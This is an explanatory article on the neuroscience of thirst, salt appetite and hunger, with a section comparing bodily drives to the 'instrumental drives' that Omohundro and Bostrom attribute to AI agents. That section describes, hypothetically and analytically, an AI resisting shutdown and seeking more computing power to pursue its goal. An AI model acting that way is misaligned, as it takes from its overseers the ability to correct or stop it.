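# Bodily drives, and whether artificial agents could have drives of their own

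## Needs, drives, learned values and goals

In psychology, a drive is an internal state, such as hunger or thirst, that moves an animal to act. Writers on artificial intelligence also use the word for a tendency, such as resisting being switched off, that a machine might have because it helps the machine achieve whatever goals it has. Both uses belong to the study of motivation, or why an agent does one thing rather than another at a given moment.

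### The same glass of water

Someone about to go for a long run has little interest in a glass of water on the kitchen table. Two hours later, the same person drinks it all and refills the glass. The runner's body has changed, because sweating removes more water than salt and leaves the blood more concentrated. The water and what the runner knows about it are the same as before.

In a thirsty runner, the *need state* is how far the blood's concentration is from its usual level. The *learned value* of water is the worth the runner has learned to assign to it over years of drinking. How strongly the runner wants water right now is a third quantity, which can rise sharply within an afternoon while the learned value stays the same.

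In *Post-Exercise Voluntary Drinking Cessation Is Associated with the Normalization of Plasma Osmolality* (Capitán-Jiménez and Aragón-Vargas, 2022), nine men cycled and ran in the heat for about two hours without drinking, until they had lost 3.6% of their body mass. Their plasma osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the liquid part of the blood, rose from 289.5 to 297.8 milliosmoles per kilogram. Their thirst, which they marked on a 100-point line, rose from 36 to 96. They then drank as much water as they liked, about 1.7 litres over 47 minutes. When they stopped, their osmolality was 287.3 and their thirst was 25. They did not feel especially full, and they had regained only about 59% of the weight they had lost. So even a need that looks simple has parts, since the concentration of the men's blood was back to normal while much of the lost fluid was still missing.

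A want can also end before the need behind it is met. Capitán-Jiménez and Aragón-Vargas note that drinking can quench thirst within seconds, long before the water affects the blood.

Water becomes less pleasant as people drink it. In *From Thirst to Satiety*, Becker, Flaisch and colleagues (2017) gave fifty identical 10-millilitre sips of water to 24 people who had drunk nothing for seven hours. On a seven-point scale, average thirst fell from 5.5 over the first ten sips to 2.3 over the last ten, and the pleasantness of the water fell from 5.8 to 3.0. Becker and colleagues raise the possibility that the repetition also bored people, but the two ratings were closely correlated (0.98).

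### Homeostasis and negative feedback

In physiology, *homeostasis* means keeping an internal quantity near a level that sustains life. The level the body maintains is the *set point*. The nine men's set point for plasma osmolality was presumably somewhere near 289, so they were about 8 units above it when they stopped exercising.

The usual mechanism is negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers a response that reduces it. A thermostat works this way, turning the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the kidneys conserve water and thirst motivates the animal to drink. Drinking is necessary because the kidneys cannot replace lost water. A *bodily drive* is a motivation whose strength rises and falls with a need state. Macmillan's *General Principles of Motivation*, a textbook chapter, describes preserving homeostasis as one of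 the main functions of such drives.

A level in the body can stay steady without the body storing a target for it. A lake keeps a roughly constant depth because more water flows out when it is high, and nothing in the lake represents the right depth. Physiologists call this kind of balance a *settling point*, and *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) reviews it alongside the set point as a rival explanation of stability. Which explanation fits body weight is still unresolved, but the idea of a defended level is better supported for blood osmolality and sodium.

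### Hull's theory and what went wrong with it

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists thought of a need as a deficit that produced an unpleasant drive. In this view, the animal acted to get rid of the drive, and the relief was the reward. The Yale psychologist Clark Hull gave this idea its most exact form. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, he looked for quantitative principles from which one could deduce the behavior of mammals in general.

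The core of the theory is a product, as UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a university teaching page on Hull's best-known student, sets it out:

reaction potential = D × H

Reaction potential, the strength of the tendency to respond, is the product of drive (D) and habit strength (H). Habit strength grows each time the response reduces the drive. Because the two factors are multiplied, reaction potential is zero in a starving rat that has never learned the maze, which has no habit strength, and in a trained rat that is not hungry, which has no drive.

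Hull later added a third factor, incentive (K), the value the animal places on the outcome. Hungry rats run faster for a bigger meal, and neither their hunger nor their training explains that. His formula became D × H × K, minus a term for inhibition, where D is drive and H is habit strength. Spence preferred H × (D + K), again minus inhibition. If there is no drive, H = 1 and K = 0.5, then Hull's version gives zero and Spence's gives 0.5, leaving inhibition out. Spence's version therefore fits better with cases like people eating cake after a large dinner, when they are no longer hungry.

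The theory declined because experiments showed that reward and drive reduction could occur separately. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews this work. Kent Berridge is a neuroscientist with a rival theory, so the review is not neutral, but the findings come from many laboratories. The most damaging experiments used electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Rats worked to switch on the current, and when experimenters delivered the same current without requiring any work, the rats began to eat, drink or mate. If reward is the reduction of a drive, a current that makes an animal hungrier should be a punishment, but the rats worked to receive it.

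In feeding experiments, too, meeting an animal's need for food, or offering to meet it, had only a weak effect on motivation. Rats that could pump food straight into their stomachs took in only about 30% of their normal calories, and in some studies they did not work for the food at all. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk but walked slowly to one where it would enter their stomachs directly. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese.

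Berridge's conclusion that reducing a drive is "surprisingly impotent" as a reward needs some qualification. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) reviews the stomach-feeding work and later results. In 1968 Holman found that rats pressed a bar for food in the stomach only when some sensation in the mouth came with it, even if that was just the feel of gnawing the bar. But Holman also found that rats came to prefer a flavor that had accompanied food in the stomach, and Sclafani's laboratory later got a 96% preference in rats that had unlimited chow and so no deficit to repair. Hungry mice learned to prefer a flavor paired with a form of glucose their bodies could not use for energy, but not one paired with fructose, which they could use. Food in the gut therefore does reinforce, but apparently because sensors there detect particular nutrients rather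 than because it restores energy, which still counts against Hull's theory.

Another result separates a need (hunger) from the thing that meets it (food). Even after rats have had enough, they eat more when they meet a *cue*, a signal that has come to predict an outcome, if it used to accompany eating while they were hungry. Being in a place where they have often been hungry does not make them eat more.

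The psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates built the alternative in the 1970s and 1980s. They held that motivation is mostly the pull of incentives, and that a need changes how strong the pull is. Hunger makes food and the signs of food more attractive, and thirst does the same for water. Berridge and the neuroscientist Terry Robinson call the pull of a cue at the moment an animal encounters it *incentive salience*, or "wanting". They use the quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire, and they also distinguish it from pleasure. In an experiment reported in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions of rats. Rats in that condition ignore food and will starve even when it is beside them, yet these rats still made the normal facial reactions to a sweet taste.

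Some scientists still think that drives push animals to act. Mice will work to switch off artificial stimulation of neurons that make them drink, and the researchers took this as a sign that thirst is unpleasant and that animals drink to end it. Berridge suspects that the stimulation was unnaturally strong. The older experiments count against explaining motivation by misery and relief alone, though nobody disputes that severe thirst is miserable.

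### Reward, value and prediction error

An incentive theory must explain how a cue gets its value. The most widely used explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from reward. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines a reward in psychology as anything an animal will work for. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number the program receives at each step.

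Value is a forecast. The value V of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, use the standard definition:

V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent does not know V at the start and has to estimate it. After each step it computes a *prediction error*, written δ, which compares what it expected with what it got plus what it now expects:

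δ = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present situation)

It then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way toward the new evidence. The fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose the sight of a water bottle currently has a value of 4, and drinking from it is worth 10. Nothing follows the drink, so the next situation has a value of zero. The error is 10 + 0 − 4 = 6. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the bottle rises by 1.2, to 5.2. After many drinks, the value approaches 10 and the error approaches zero. If the bottle is later empty, the error is negative and the value drops.

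Value also spreads backward to earlier signals. Suppose the sound of the refrigerator door comes one step before the sight of the bottle and starts with a value of zero. No reward arrives at the sound, but the sight of the bottle now has a value of 5.2. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 5.2 = 4.68, and the sound acquires a value of about 0.94.

This calculation does not include thirst. A runner who learned the value of the bottle when parched still has the same stored value for it after drinking two litres of water. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a cue's current motivational value equals its learned value only if the body is in a state similar to the one in which the learning took place.

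An agent can avoid part of this problem by planning. A planner uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to compare its options before acting. Researchers call this *model-based* control, and they call reliance on stored values *model-free* control. Using stored values is faster and takes less computation, but the values are slow to correct. A planner can change course as soon as it knows that an outcome has become worthless.

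Experimenters distinguish habits from goal-directed actions by reducing the value of the reward outside the task. They train a rat to press a lever for a certain food, let it eat its fill of that food elsewhere, and then return it to the lever. A rat with little training stops pressing. After long training, as Rolls describes, the rat often presses anyway out of habit, because the lever now triggers the response directly, regardless of the food's value.

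Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning also differ in what the animal learns about. In *Pavlovian conditioning*, a cue predicts an outcome whatever the animal does, as when a dog salivates at a bell that has been followed by food. In *instrumental conditioning*, the animal's own action produces the outcome, as when a rat presses a lever and gets a pellet. The sound of someone else filling a glass is a Pavlovian cue for water, and turning on the tap is an instrumental action. Zhang and colleagues treat Pavlovian "wanting", instrumental habits and planning as processes that run side by side in one brain and can therefore conflict. For example, a person who has decided on reflection not to drink alcohol can still feel an urge to drink when they see a bottle.

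### Goals, and two meanings of "drive"

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with another goal. For someone who saves money to travel and travels for the joy of it, money is an instrumental goal and joy is a final one. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosopher's analysis of motivation in advanced machines, Bostrom (2012) observes that people usually value their own survival for itself. An artificial agent need not, but it could still have reason to stay in existence because it could then do more to achieve its goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals.

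The computer scientist Steve Omohundro called such shared instrumental goals "drives". In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a machine that aims to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once it is off. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) likens these tendencies to human and animal drives because both operate unless something opposes them.

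Bodily drives and *instrumental drives* are only slightly alike. Bodily drives are built into the animal. A newborn gets hungry without any reasoning, and hunger returns regularly whatever else the animal is pursuing. It grows with the need and fades when the need is met. An instrumental drive is a conclusion drawn from a goal and some beliefs about the world, so it may disappear if either changes. If the chess machine learns that an identical copy will take over its games, it loses most of its reason to resist the off switch. An instrumental drive also has no natural point at which it is satisfied. The nine men stopped after 1.7 litres, but more computing power might always help the machine win a few more games.

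Bostrom objects to the word "drive" for a related reason. It suggests an urge that a person feels and sometimes resists with willpower, but an instrumental goal need not involve any feeling. For example, most adults have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but people don't call this a drive.

The two kinds of drive also require different abilities. Hunger requires no foresight, but to infer that it should avoid being switched off, a chess-playing agent needs a model in which being switched off leads to no more chess. Bostrom accordingly expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognize such reasons. A program with only stored values could still come to avoid its off switch if being switched off had reduced its reward in training, but that would be ordinary learning from experience.

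A person can have a drive without a matching goal, or the reverse. A hiker about to cross a desert may drink a litre of water without being thirsty, because the map shows a long dry stretch ahead. If the same hiker is lost and parched the next day, they will want water whether or not drinking is part of a plan.

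## How the body's needs reach the brain's motivation system

A shortage in the body changes behavior only if the brain detects it. The brain detects shortages of salt, water and food with separate small groups of neurons, which respond to hormones or to the blood itself. These groups affect the neurons that release dopamine. Most of the detailed evidence comes from mice and rats, because researchers can genetically alter chosen neurons in these animals, record the neurons' activity, and turn them on or off with light or a drug.

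### From a sodium shortage to an appetite for salt

The body keeps the blood's sodium concentration between 135 and 145 millimoles per litre, according to the Caltech news article *Newly discovered brain circuit controls an aversion to salty tastes*. When an animal loses sodium, its blood volume falls and the levels of two hormones rise. Angiotensin II narrows the blood vessels and stimulates the adrenal glands to release aldosterone, which makes the kidneys retain sodium. Because the kidneys cannot replace lost sodium, the animal has to eat some, and both hormones also act on the brain to make it do so.

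Aldosterone acts on the *HSD2 neurons*, a tiny group in the hindbrain named after an enzyme they contain. Without this enzyme, the neurons could hardly detect aldosterone, because cortisol, a stress hormone about 100 times as concentrated in the blood, attaches to the same receptor. The enzyme breaks cortisol down, which leaves some of the receptors free for aldosterone.

Gasparini, Peltekian and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Aldosterone-induced salt appetite requires HSD2 neurons* that a mouse has only about 239 HSD2 neurons. They first checked whether realistic amounts of the hormone aldosterone could produce a salt appetite. In mice on a sodium-free diet, the fluid around the brain contained 19 to 47 nanograms of aldosterone per decilitre. When the researchers infused aldosterone into the brains of other mice, salt drinking peaked at nearly the same concentration, 34 to 47 nanograms per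 decilitre. They then killed the HSD2 neurons with a toxin, and aldosterone no longer made the mice drink salt water. One mouse that kept more than half of its HSD2 neurons drank about as much salt water as the untreated mice.

This result applies to the salt appetite that aldosterone produces, which may be only part of an animal's salt appetite. A review, *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure*, cites experiments in which suppressing HSD2 neurons weakened salt appetite without abolishing it, and in which activating them had no effect unless the animal also received angiotensin II. However, Gasparini and colleagues got mice to drink more salt water by stimulating HSD2 neurons alone. An injection of the activating drug increased their intake, and a continuous infusion increased it more. Even if HSD2 neurons can produce some appetite by themselves,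 aldosterone and angiotensin II probably work together in a sodium-depleted animal.

HSD2 neurons excite a second group of neurons in a nearby area called the pre-locus coeruleus. *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite* (Lee, Augustine and colleagues, 2019) reports that switching this group on with light made mice that had plenty of sodium lick rock salt and a concentrated salt solution that they would normally avoid. Switching the same neurons off in sodium-depleted mice cut their salt intake by 75%, according to the review *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite*. The mice also disliked the stimulation, avoiding the side of a box where the light came on and pressing a lever that paused it for 20 seconds. Mice also press a lever to stop stimulation of thirst neurons, so the unpleasantness that Hull's generation attributed to drives seems to exist, even if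 relief from it doesn't make salt attractive.

Concentrated salt activates the taste pathways for bitter and sour, so a mouse needs more than an appetite for salt to swallow a strong solution. *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence*, a doctoral thesis by Yameng Zhang (2026), describes a separate group of neurons that reduces the aversion to concentrated salt. These neurons are in the subfornical organ, a small structure in the forebrain, and carry a receptor called Ptger3.

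The two groups had different effects when the researchers stimulated them:

- With the hindbrain appetite neurons switched on, mice drank weak salt water eagerly but refused it if it contained bitter quinine. Sodium-depleted mice accepted the same mixture.
- With the forebrain Ptger3 neurons switched on, mice did not start drinking anything. But if they were already thirsty, they drank strong salt water and bitter solutions that thirsty mice usually reject.

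Silencing the Ptger3 neurons in sodium-depleted mice made the mice refuse salty water containing quinine. Destroying either group of neurons left the other responding normally to sodium loss, so the two groups work independently. The nerves from the tongue responded to salt in much the same way whether or not the mouse needed it, which suggests the change in taste happens in the brain. The need for sodium therefore affects behavior in at least two ways, by making salt more attractive and its bad taste easier to tolerate.

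### Detecting thirst and hunger

The subfornical organ also contains neurons for thirst. The blood-brain barrier is unusually permeable there and in a neighboring structure, the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis (OVLT), so cells in both can respond directly to the blood. According to a review by Szczepanska-Sadowska (2025), *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*, specialized channels in both structures respond to the local concentration of sodium, and many of the neurons also respond to the hormone angiotensin II. In one set of experiments on rats, 64% of OVLT neurons responded to both concentrated salt and angiotensin II. Damage to these regions reduces thirst.

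Thirst comes in two forms. *Osmotic thirst* follows a rise in the concentration of the blood, and plain water relieves it. *Hypovolemic thirst* follows a loss of fluid, for example through sweating, and comes with an appetite for salts, since replacing all of the fluid with plain water would dilute the blood. This may explain why the nine men who exercised in the heat, with only water to drink, stopped drinking before they had replaced all the fluid they lost.

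Zhang reports that Ptger3 neurons in the subfornical organ become active after a loss of sodium or fluid volume, while osmotic thirst activates different cells beside them. A mouse that needs only water therefore does not become more tolerant of strong salt. Consuming more salt would increase its need for water.

The best-studied hunger detectors are the *AgRP neurons*, at the base of the hypothalamus. They become active when an animal goes without food, and their activity changes slowly with its energy balance. Like the salt neurons, they alter taste. *Recent advances in the characterization of genetically defined neurons* (Nakajima, 2024) reviews experiments in which activating AgRP neurons made mice like sweet solutions more and tolerate bitter and sour ones better. The signal passes through the lateral hypothalamus, then splits into one path that makes sweetness more appealing and another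 that makes bitterness less aversive. Tolerating bitterness may help a starving animal that has only spoiled food. Taste preferences return to normal once the animal has eaten or has recovered its sodium.

### How a need changes the response to a cue

These detectors would be of limited use if they affected only how food and water taste, because an animal has to find them first, largely by following cues. Dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, respond to such cues with bursts of activity. They release dopamine in several places, including the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in turning motivation into action.

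*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of hunger and thirst on the same eleven mice. The researchers trained the mice with two tones. After one tone, a mouse could get a food pellet by poking its nose into one port, and after the other, it could get a few drops of water from a second port. It had five seconds to choose the right one. The mice were mildly short of both food and water during training. The researchers then withheld one or the other overnight and gave the mice 50 trials with the tones in random order. They ran the same test while measuring the activity of dopamine neurons through an optical fiber.

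| | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Trials completed, hungry mice | 68.4% | 28.8% |
| Trials completed, thirsty mice | 28.3% | 69.9% |
| Peak dopamine-neuron response, hungry mice | 7.58 | 4.62 |
| Peak dopamine-neuron response, thirsty mice | 4.41 | 8.40 |

The peak responses in the table are in standard deviations of the signal. Thirsty mice also reached the water port faster than the food port (median 1.9 seconds versus 2.9), and hungry mice reached the food port faster.

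One night without food or water was enough to reverse which tone had the stronger effect. The mice had already learned both tones well, and each tone still signalled the same reward. A general drive like the one in Hull's formula would, by itself, have strengthened the responses to both tones. The results fit better with the incentive theories of Bindra and Toates, in which a need makes the things that would meet it more attractive. However, the tone for the less needed reward still produced a peak more than half as large. The dopamine neurons also stayed active for several seconds after the tone for the needed reward, although the eating or drinking that followed may explain this.

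The researchers then used a tiny lens to watch individual dopamine neurons. They found that 72% of the neurons recorded in hungry mice, and 62% in thirsty mice, responded to both tones. A neuron that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. Hunger and thirst therefore seem to act on a largely shared group of dopamine neurons, rather than each exciting a separate group for food or water.

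In another experiment, Mamaligas and colleagues made well-fed mice artificially hungry by activating their AgRP neurons with a drug. In five such mice, the share of food trials completed rose from about 22% to 65%. Among the neurons that responded to the food tone, the average response rose from 2.4 to 6.1 standard deviations, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. By one measure, the response to the food tone was larger than in mice that had gone without food overnight. The drug may have driven the AgRP neurons harder than natural hunger does, but that does not explain why only the response to the food tone increased.

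All of these mice had already eaten while hungry and drunk while thirsty. Experiments with salt cues test whether a need can change how strongly a cue attracts an animal even the first time the animal has that need.

### From hunger to dopamine

AgRP neurons have no direct connection to the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues looked for an indirect one in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026). Activating AgRP neurons in mice with no food in front of them did not raise the average level of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, although brief dopamine events became somewhat more frequent. When the researchers presented food, the dopamine response was much larger than usual. Inhibiting AgRP neurons in hungry mice had the opposite effect.

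To find out how this works, the researchers activated the AgRP neurons and an hour later measured the small currents arriving at dopamine neurons in slices of the animals' brains. Inhibitory currents arrived 0.62 times per second, compared with 1.32 in control mice, a reduction of 53%. The measurements came from 31 cells in 12 mice, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 19% to 73%. Excitatory currents did not change. Hunger seems to reduce the inhibition of dopamine neurons, so that they are little more active than usual until food appears and then respond strongly.

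AgRP neurons send branches to many parts of the brain, and Bacharach and colleagues stimulated six of these branches separately. Stimulating the branch to the paraventricular hypothalamus, a region long known to help limit food intake, increased the dopamine response to food the most. AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y there, a chemical that inhibits a group of local neurons. Inhibiting that group directly also made mice eat more and release more dopamine when they saw food. Stimulating the branch to the lateral hypothalamus, which has well-known connections to dopamine neurons, had little effect on dopamine, although the researchers had expected a larger one.

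Experience with the food also mattered. On two days, the researchers activated AgRP neurons and gave the mice chocolate-flavored pellets, which were new to them on the first day. The dopamine response was modest that day and much larger on the second. Hunger apparently amplifies the value an animal has learned to assign to a food, and a new food has little learned value to amplify. Rodents are also wary of unfamiliar foods, so some of the increase may have come from the mice getting used to the pellets.

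It is harder to explain why the effect is limited to food. A dopamine neuron with less inhibition should respond more strongly to everything, but activating AgRP neurons reduced the dopamine response to cocaine and did not increase the response to a plastic tube. Bacharach and colleagues consider two explanations. AgRP neurons might influence a set of dopamine neurons that respond only to food, or hunger might strengthen food-related signals on their way to dopamine neurons that respond to many rewards. Single-neuron recordings by Mamaligas and colleagues favor the second explanation and suggest that hunger may alter an early stage of sensory processing, before a sight or sound reaches the dopamine system.

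### Whether the drive depends on dopamine

Dopamine released during encounters with food helps turn hunger driven by AgRP neurons into eating. To test whether the larger dopamine response to food affects eating or is only a by-product of hunger, Bacharach and colleagues inhibited dopamine neurons at particular moments in mice with active AgRP neurons. Inhibition during the first five minutes after food arrived reduced how much the mice ate over the next half hour, but inhibition from the tenth to the fifteenth minute did not. When the researchers inhibited the neurons only while a mouse was approaching food, it approached just as often but ate much less.

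Salt appetite seems to depend on dopamine much less, even though dopamine neurons respond to salt in a similar way. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) played a tone to six rats and then gave them either sugar water or strong salt water. When the rats had enough sodium, the salt water reduced their dopamine neurons' activity below its resting level. When the same rats were short of sodium, the salt water produced a larger surge than the sugar water did.

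Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens with a drug did not reduce salt appetite in sodium-depleted rats. Silencing the nucleus accumbens altogether made them drink less salt water, but they still licked it about 320 times in an hour, while they almost stopped drinking plain water. But blocking dopamine receptors in the same region did reduce the eating that AgRP neurons cause. Dopamine neurons evidently receive information about several needs, but an animal short of sodium can act on that need without the dopamine signal in the nucleus accumbens.

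### How the drive switches off

Negative feedback works badly when the correction takes time to register. If a thirsty animal kept drinking until the water reached its blood, it would drink far too much. For salt, taste provides an early signal. Lee and colleagues found that one second of contact with salt water quieted the appetite neurons in the mouse hindbrain for several minutes. A drug that blocks the sodium taste receptor prevented this. Potassium chloride, a different salt, did not quiet the neurons, and neither did salt put straight into the stomach. Mice given salt this way went on to eat as much salt as before, and their appetite fell only after about two hours of infusion. Putting water into the stomachs of thirsty mice, or sugar into the stomachs of hungry ones, reduced intake much sooner.

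A brief taste cannot satisfy the appetite for long, though, if the animal still lacks sodium. In the preprint *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) infused salt water into the mouths of rats while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Only sodium-depleted rats reacted to the infusions as something they wanted. With a strong solution, this reaction faded during the session, along with the dopamine response, but the reaction persisted when the solution was weak.

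In the rats that reached satiation, the change was abrupt. Dopamine fell first, and the behavior changed shortly afterward. Both changes came only after a rat had received enough sodium to replace what depletion typically removes. Both solutions tasted of salt, so the rats' brains must have kept track of the amount, either by adding up the taste over time or by detecting the sodium as the body absorbed it. The order of events suggests that the fall in dopamine might cause the change in behavior, but the drug experiment by Verharen and colleagues gives reason to doubt that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens controls salt intake.

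Thirst fades within seconds of drinking. Lee and colleagues write that earlier work attributed this to the motion of gulping. The preprint *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. The researchers used *sham drinking*, which lets an animal drink without becoming rehydrated, and recorded from the neurons that promote thirst. These neurons quickly became less active, although the body had absorbed no water. Their activity fell further the more the animal drank, and the effect lasted for tens of minutes after the animal stopped drinking. The effect required water to pass through the mouth, and licking or swallowing alone did not produce it.

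The effect weakened with repeated sham drinking, which suggests that water in the mouth acts as a learned cue for rehydration rather than triggering a fixed reflex. The cue loses its effect when rehydration repeatedly fails to follow. Further experiments with concentrated salt water showed that the prediction could change in both directions. *The Neural Basis of Pre-gastric Satiation*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same work, identifies the animals as rats and locates the thirst neurons in the median preoptic nucleus, next to the OVLT. It also reports that early fullness during eating depends on the mouth detecting calories, and that sweetness alone does not produce it.

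Learning therefore determines which cues attract a thirsty animal and allows the animal to stop drinking before its need state has changed. If the animal predicts wrongly, it stops too early or too late, but experience then corrects the prediction.

### What is uncertain about people

Gasparini and colleagues found HSD2 neurons in three human brainstems, about 958 in each on average, in the same location as in rodents and with a similar shape. Nobody has shown that these neurons make people want salt. The indirect evidence comes from patients whose bodies produce too much aldosterone. Some report salt cravings, and those with aldosterone-producing tumors eat the most sodium, but many other things affect a patient's diet. Western diets contain plenty of sodium, so a healthy person's craving for potato chips may have little to do with a shortage.

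Szczepanska-Sadowska describes brain-scan studies in which an infusion of concentrated salt water made healthy men thirsty and activated the hypothalamus, the insula and the cingulate cortex, among other regions. Drinking water could stop this activation. Fasting also increases the human brain's response to food and food cues. But these scans measure whole regions, so they cannot show whether human dopamine neurons respond to both food and water cues, as those of mice do, or whether hunger reduces the inhibition those neurons receive.

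Researchers also don't know whether people have to learn that water in the mouth will relieve their thirst. The study by Becker and colleagues doesn't settle this, because the fifty sips of water were rehydrating the participants, who had all been drinking their whole lives. A direct test would need people who drink repeatedly without absorbing the water.

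## The experiment in which a disgusting salt cue became attractive at once

Most laboratory rats never run short of sodium, because their food contains salt. Researchers can therefore give an adult rat a need it has never had and see how it responds to cues it learned beforehand. Robinson and Berridge (2013) did this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, using a cue for a taste that rats find disgusting. The Robinson here is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson.

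### Training the rats to avoid a lever

Robinson and Berridge fitted each of twelve female rats with a thin tube that could deliver liquid into the mouth. They needed the tube because rats usually won't drink a 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. Three metal levers could slide out of the test chamber's walls. One came out with a sound just before a squirt of the salt solution, and another came out with a different sound just before a squirt of 17% sucrose solution. The third was unrelated to either liquid. The liquid arrived whatever the rat did, so this was Pavlovian conditioning.

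After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall. They approached the sucrose lever and nibbled it, as rats often do with a cue for food.

Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete sodium, and deoxycorticosterone, a hormone that acts like aldosterone. By the next day the rats had a strong appetite for salt, apparently for the first time in their lives.

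### Why the first test left out the salt

In the first half of the test, the levers came out but no liquid followed. If the salt had followed, the rats would have found that it now tasted good, and a single squirt might have taught them to like the lever. Without it, everything they knew about the lever came from days when the salt was disgusting.

Suppose that a rat learns only from prediction errors, and that training has left the salt lever with a value of −8. When the lever first appears in the test, its value is still −8, so the rat should back away. No salt follows, so the error is 0 − (−8) = 8. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value rises to −6.4, and after ten appearances without salt it is about −0.9. The rat might stop minding the lever, but it would have no reason to want it.

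### What the rats did

The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went straight to it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Most approached only when the lever appeared, even if they had been far away a moment before, although one went to the spot in advance. Over 80% of the rats also responded to the lever with the tongue movements and paw licking that sweet tastes normally produce.

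The rats treated the other two levers much as before. They already nibbled the sucrose lever so often that a further increase might have been hard to detect, which makes the third lever the better check. They almost never approached it on any day, so the injections probably hadn't just made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

In the second half of the test, Robinson and Berridge delivered the salt again. During training, the rats had gaped and shaken their heads when they tasted it. Now they mostly licked, making about 40 times as many positive reactions as on any earlier day and fewer than half as many disgust reactions. Tasting the salt did not make the lever more attractive than it already was.

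That night the rats could drink a weaker, 3% salt solution in their home cages. They drank 20.67 millilitres on average, compared with 2.67 in their normal state, which confirmed that the injections had worked. Their intake returned to normal over the next two to five days.

### After the rats recovered their sodium

Five days after the test, with their sodium back in balance, the rats saw the salt lever again without any salt. They were significantly less attracted to it than when they were short of sodium. Robinson and Berridge write that its value "partly flipped back", although in the caption to their chart they describe the new level as similar to the one before the injections.

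The rats had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they liked it, so their most recent experiences of the lever and the salt together were good. If the lever's value depended only on experience, it should have stayed attractive. The drop therefore supports the idea that the attraction depended on the need state and faded with it.

The result does not show that the rats' original aversion had survived intact. They clearly still knew that the lever predicted a salty taste, and they found that taste unpleasant again now that they had enough sodium. Their brains could have stored the old dislike or produced it again from the expected taste. The rats had also been drinking the 3% solution while they recovered, so they may have learned that salt was becoming less enjoyable. If the value only partly reverted, the good experiences may have had a lasting effect.

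Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's pull each time the animal meets it. In their formula, the brain's current state adjusts the cue's learned value. They contrast this with a common view in addiction research, that a cue can trigger a craving only because of the rewards that followed it in the past. The salt lever had never led to a reward, so their result is a clear exception to that view. They also suggest that drugs could make people crave things they know to be unpleasant, but an experiment with salt is only indirect evidence for that.

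### Which parts of the brain were active

Robinson and Berridge used 21 other rats to look for brain regions involved in the change. They measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity, in four groups:

- rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium
- rats that were short of sodium but saw no lever and tasted no salt
- rats that tasted salt while short of sodium
- rats in normal sodium balance

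Compared with the rats in normal sodium balance, the first group had 1,700% more Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens, over 600% more in part of the ventral pallidum (a nearby region involved in reward), and over 450% more in the ventral tegmental area. Sodium shortage without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions.

Robinson and Berridge take this as evidence that the lever and the need acted together. However, they describe no group that saw the salt lever while in normal balance, so it is unclear how much activity the lever would have caused by itself. The groups were also small, and an apparent increase of over 333% in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant.

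Fos also can't show whether the activity made the rats approach the lever. Verharen and colleagues' rats kept drinking salt water even without the dopamine signal in the nucleus accumbens, but a cue's attraction might depend on dopamine more than drinking does.

### Earlier experiments with salt

Earlier experiments had shown that rats could use what they had learned about salt when they first needed it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the learning has no visible effect until it becomes useful.

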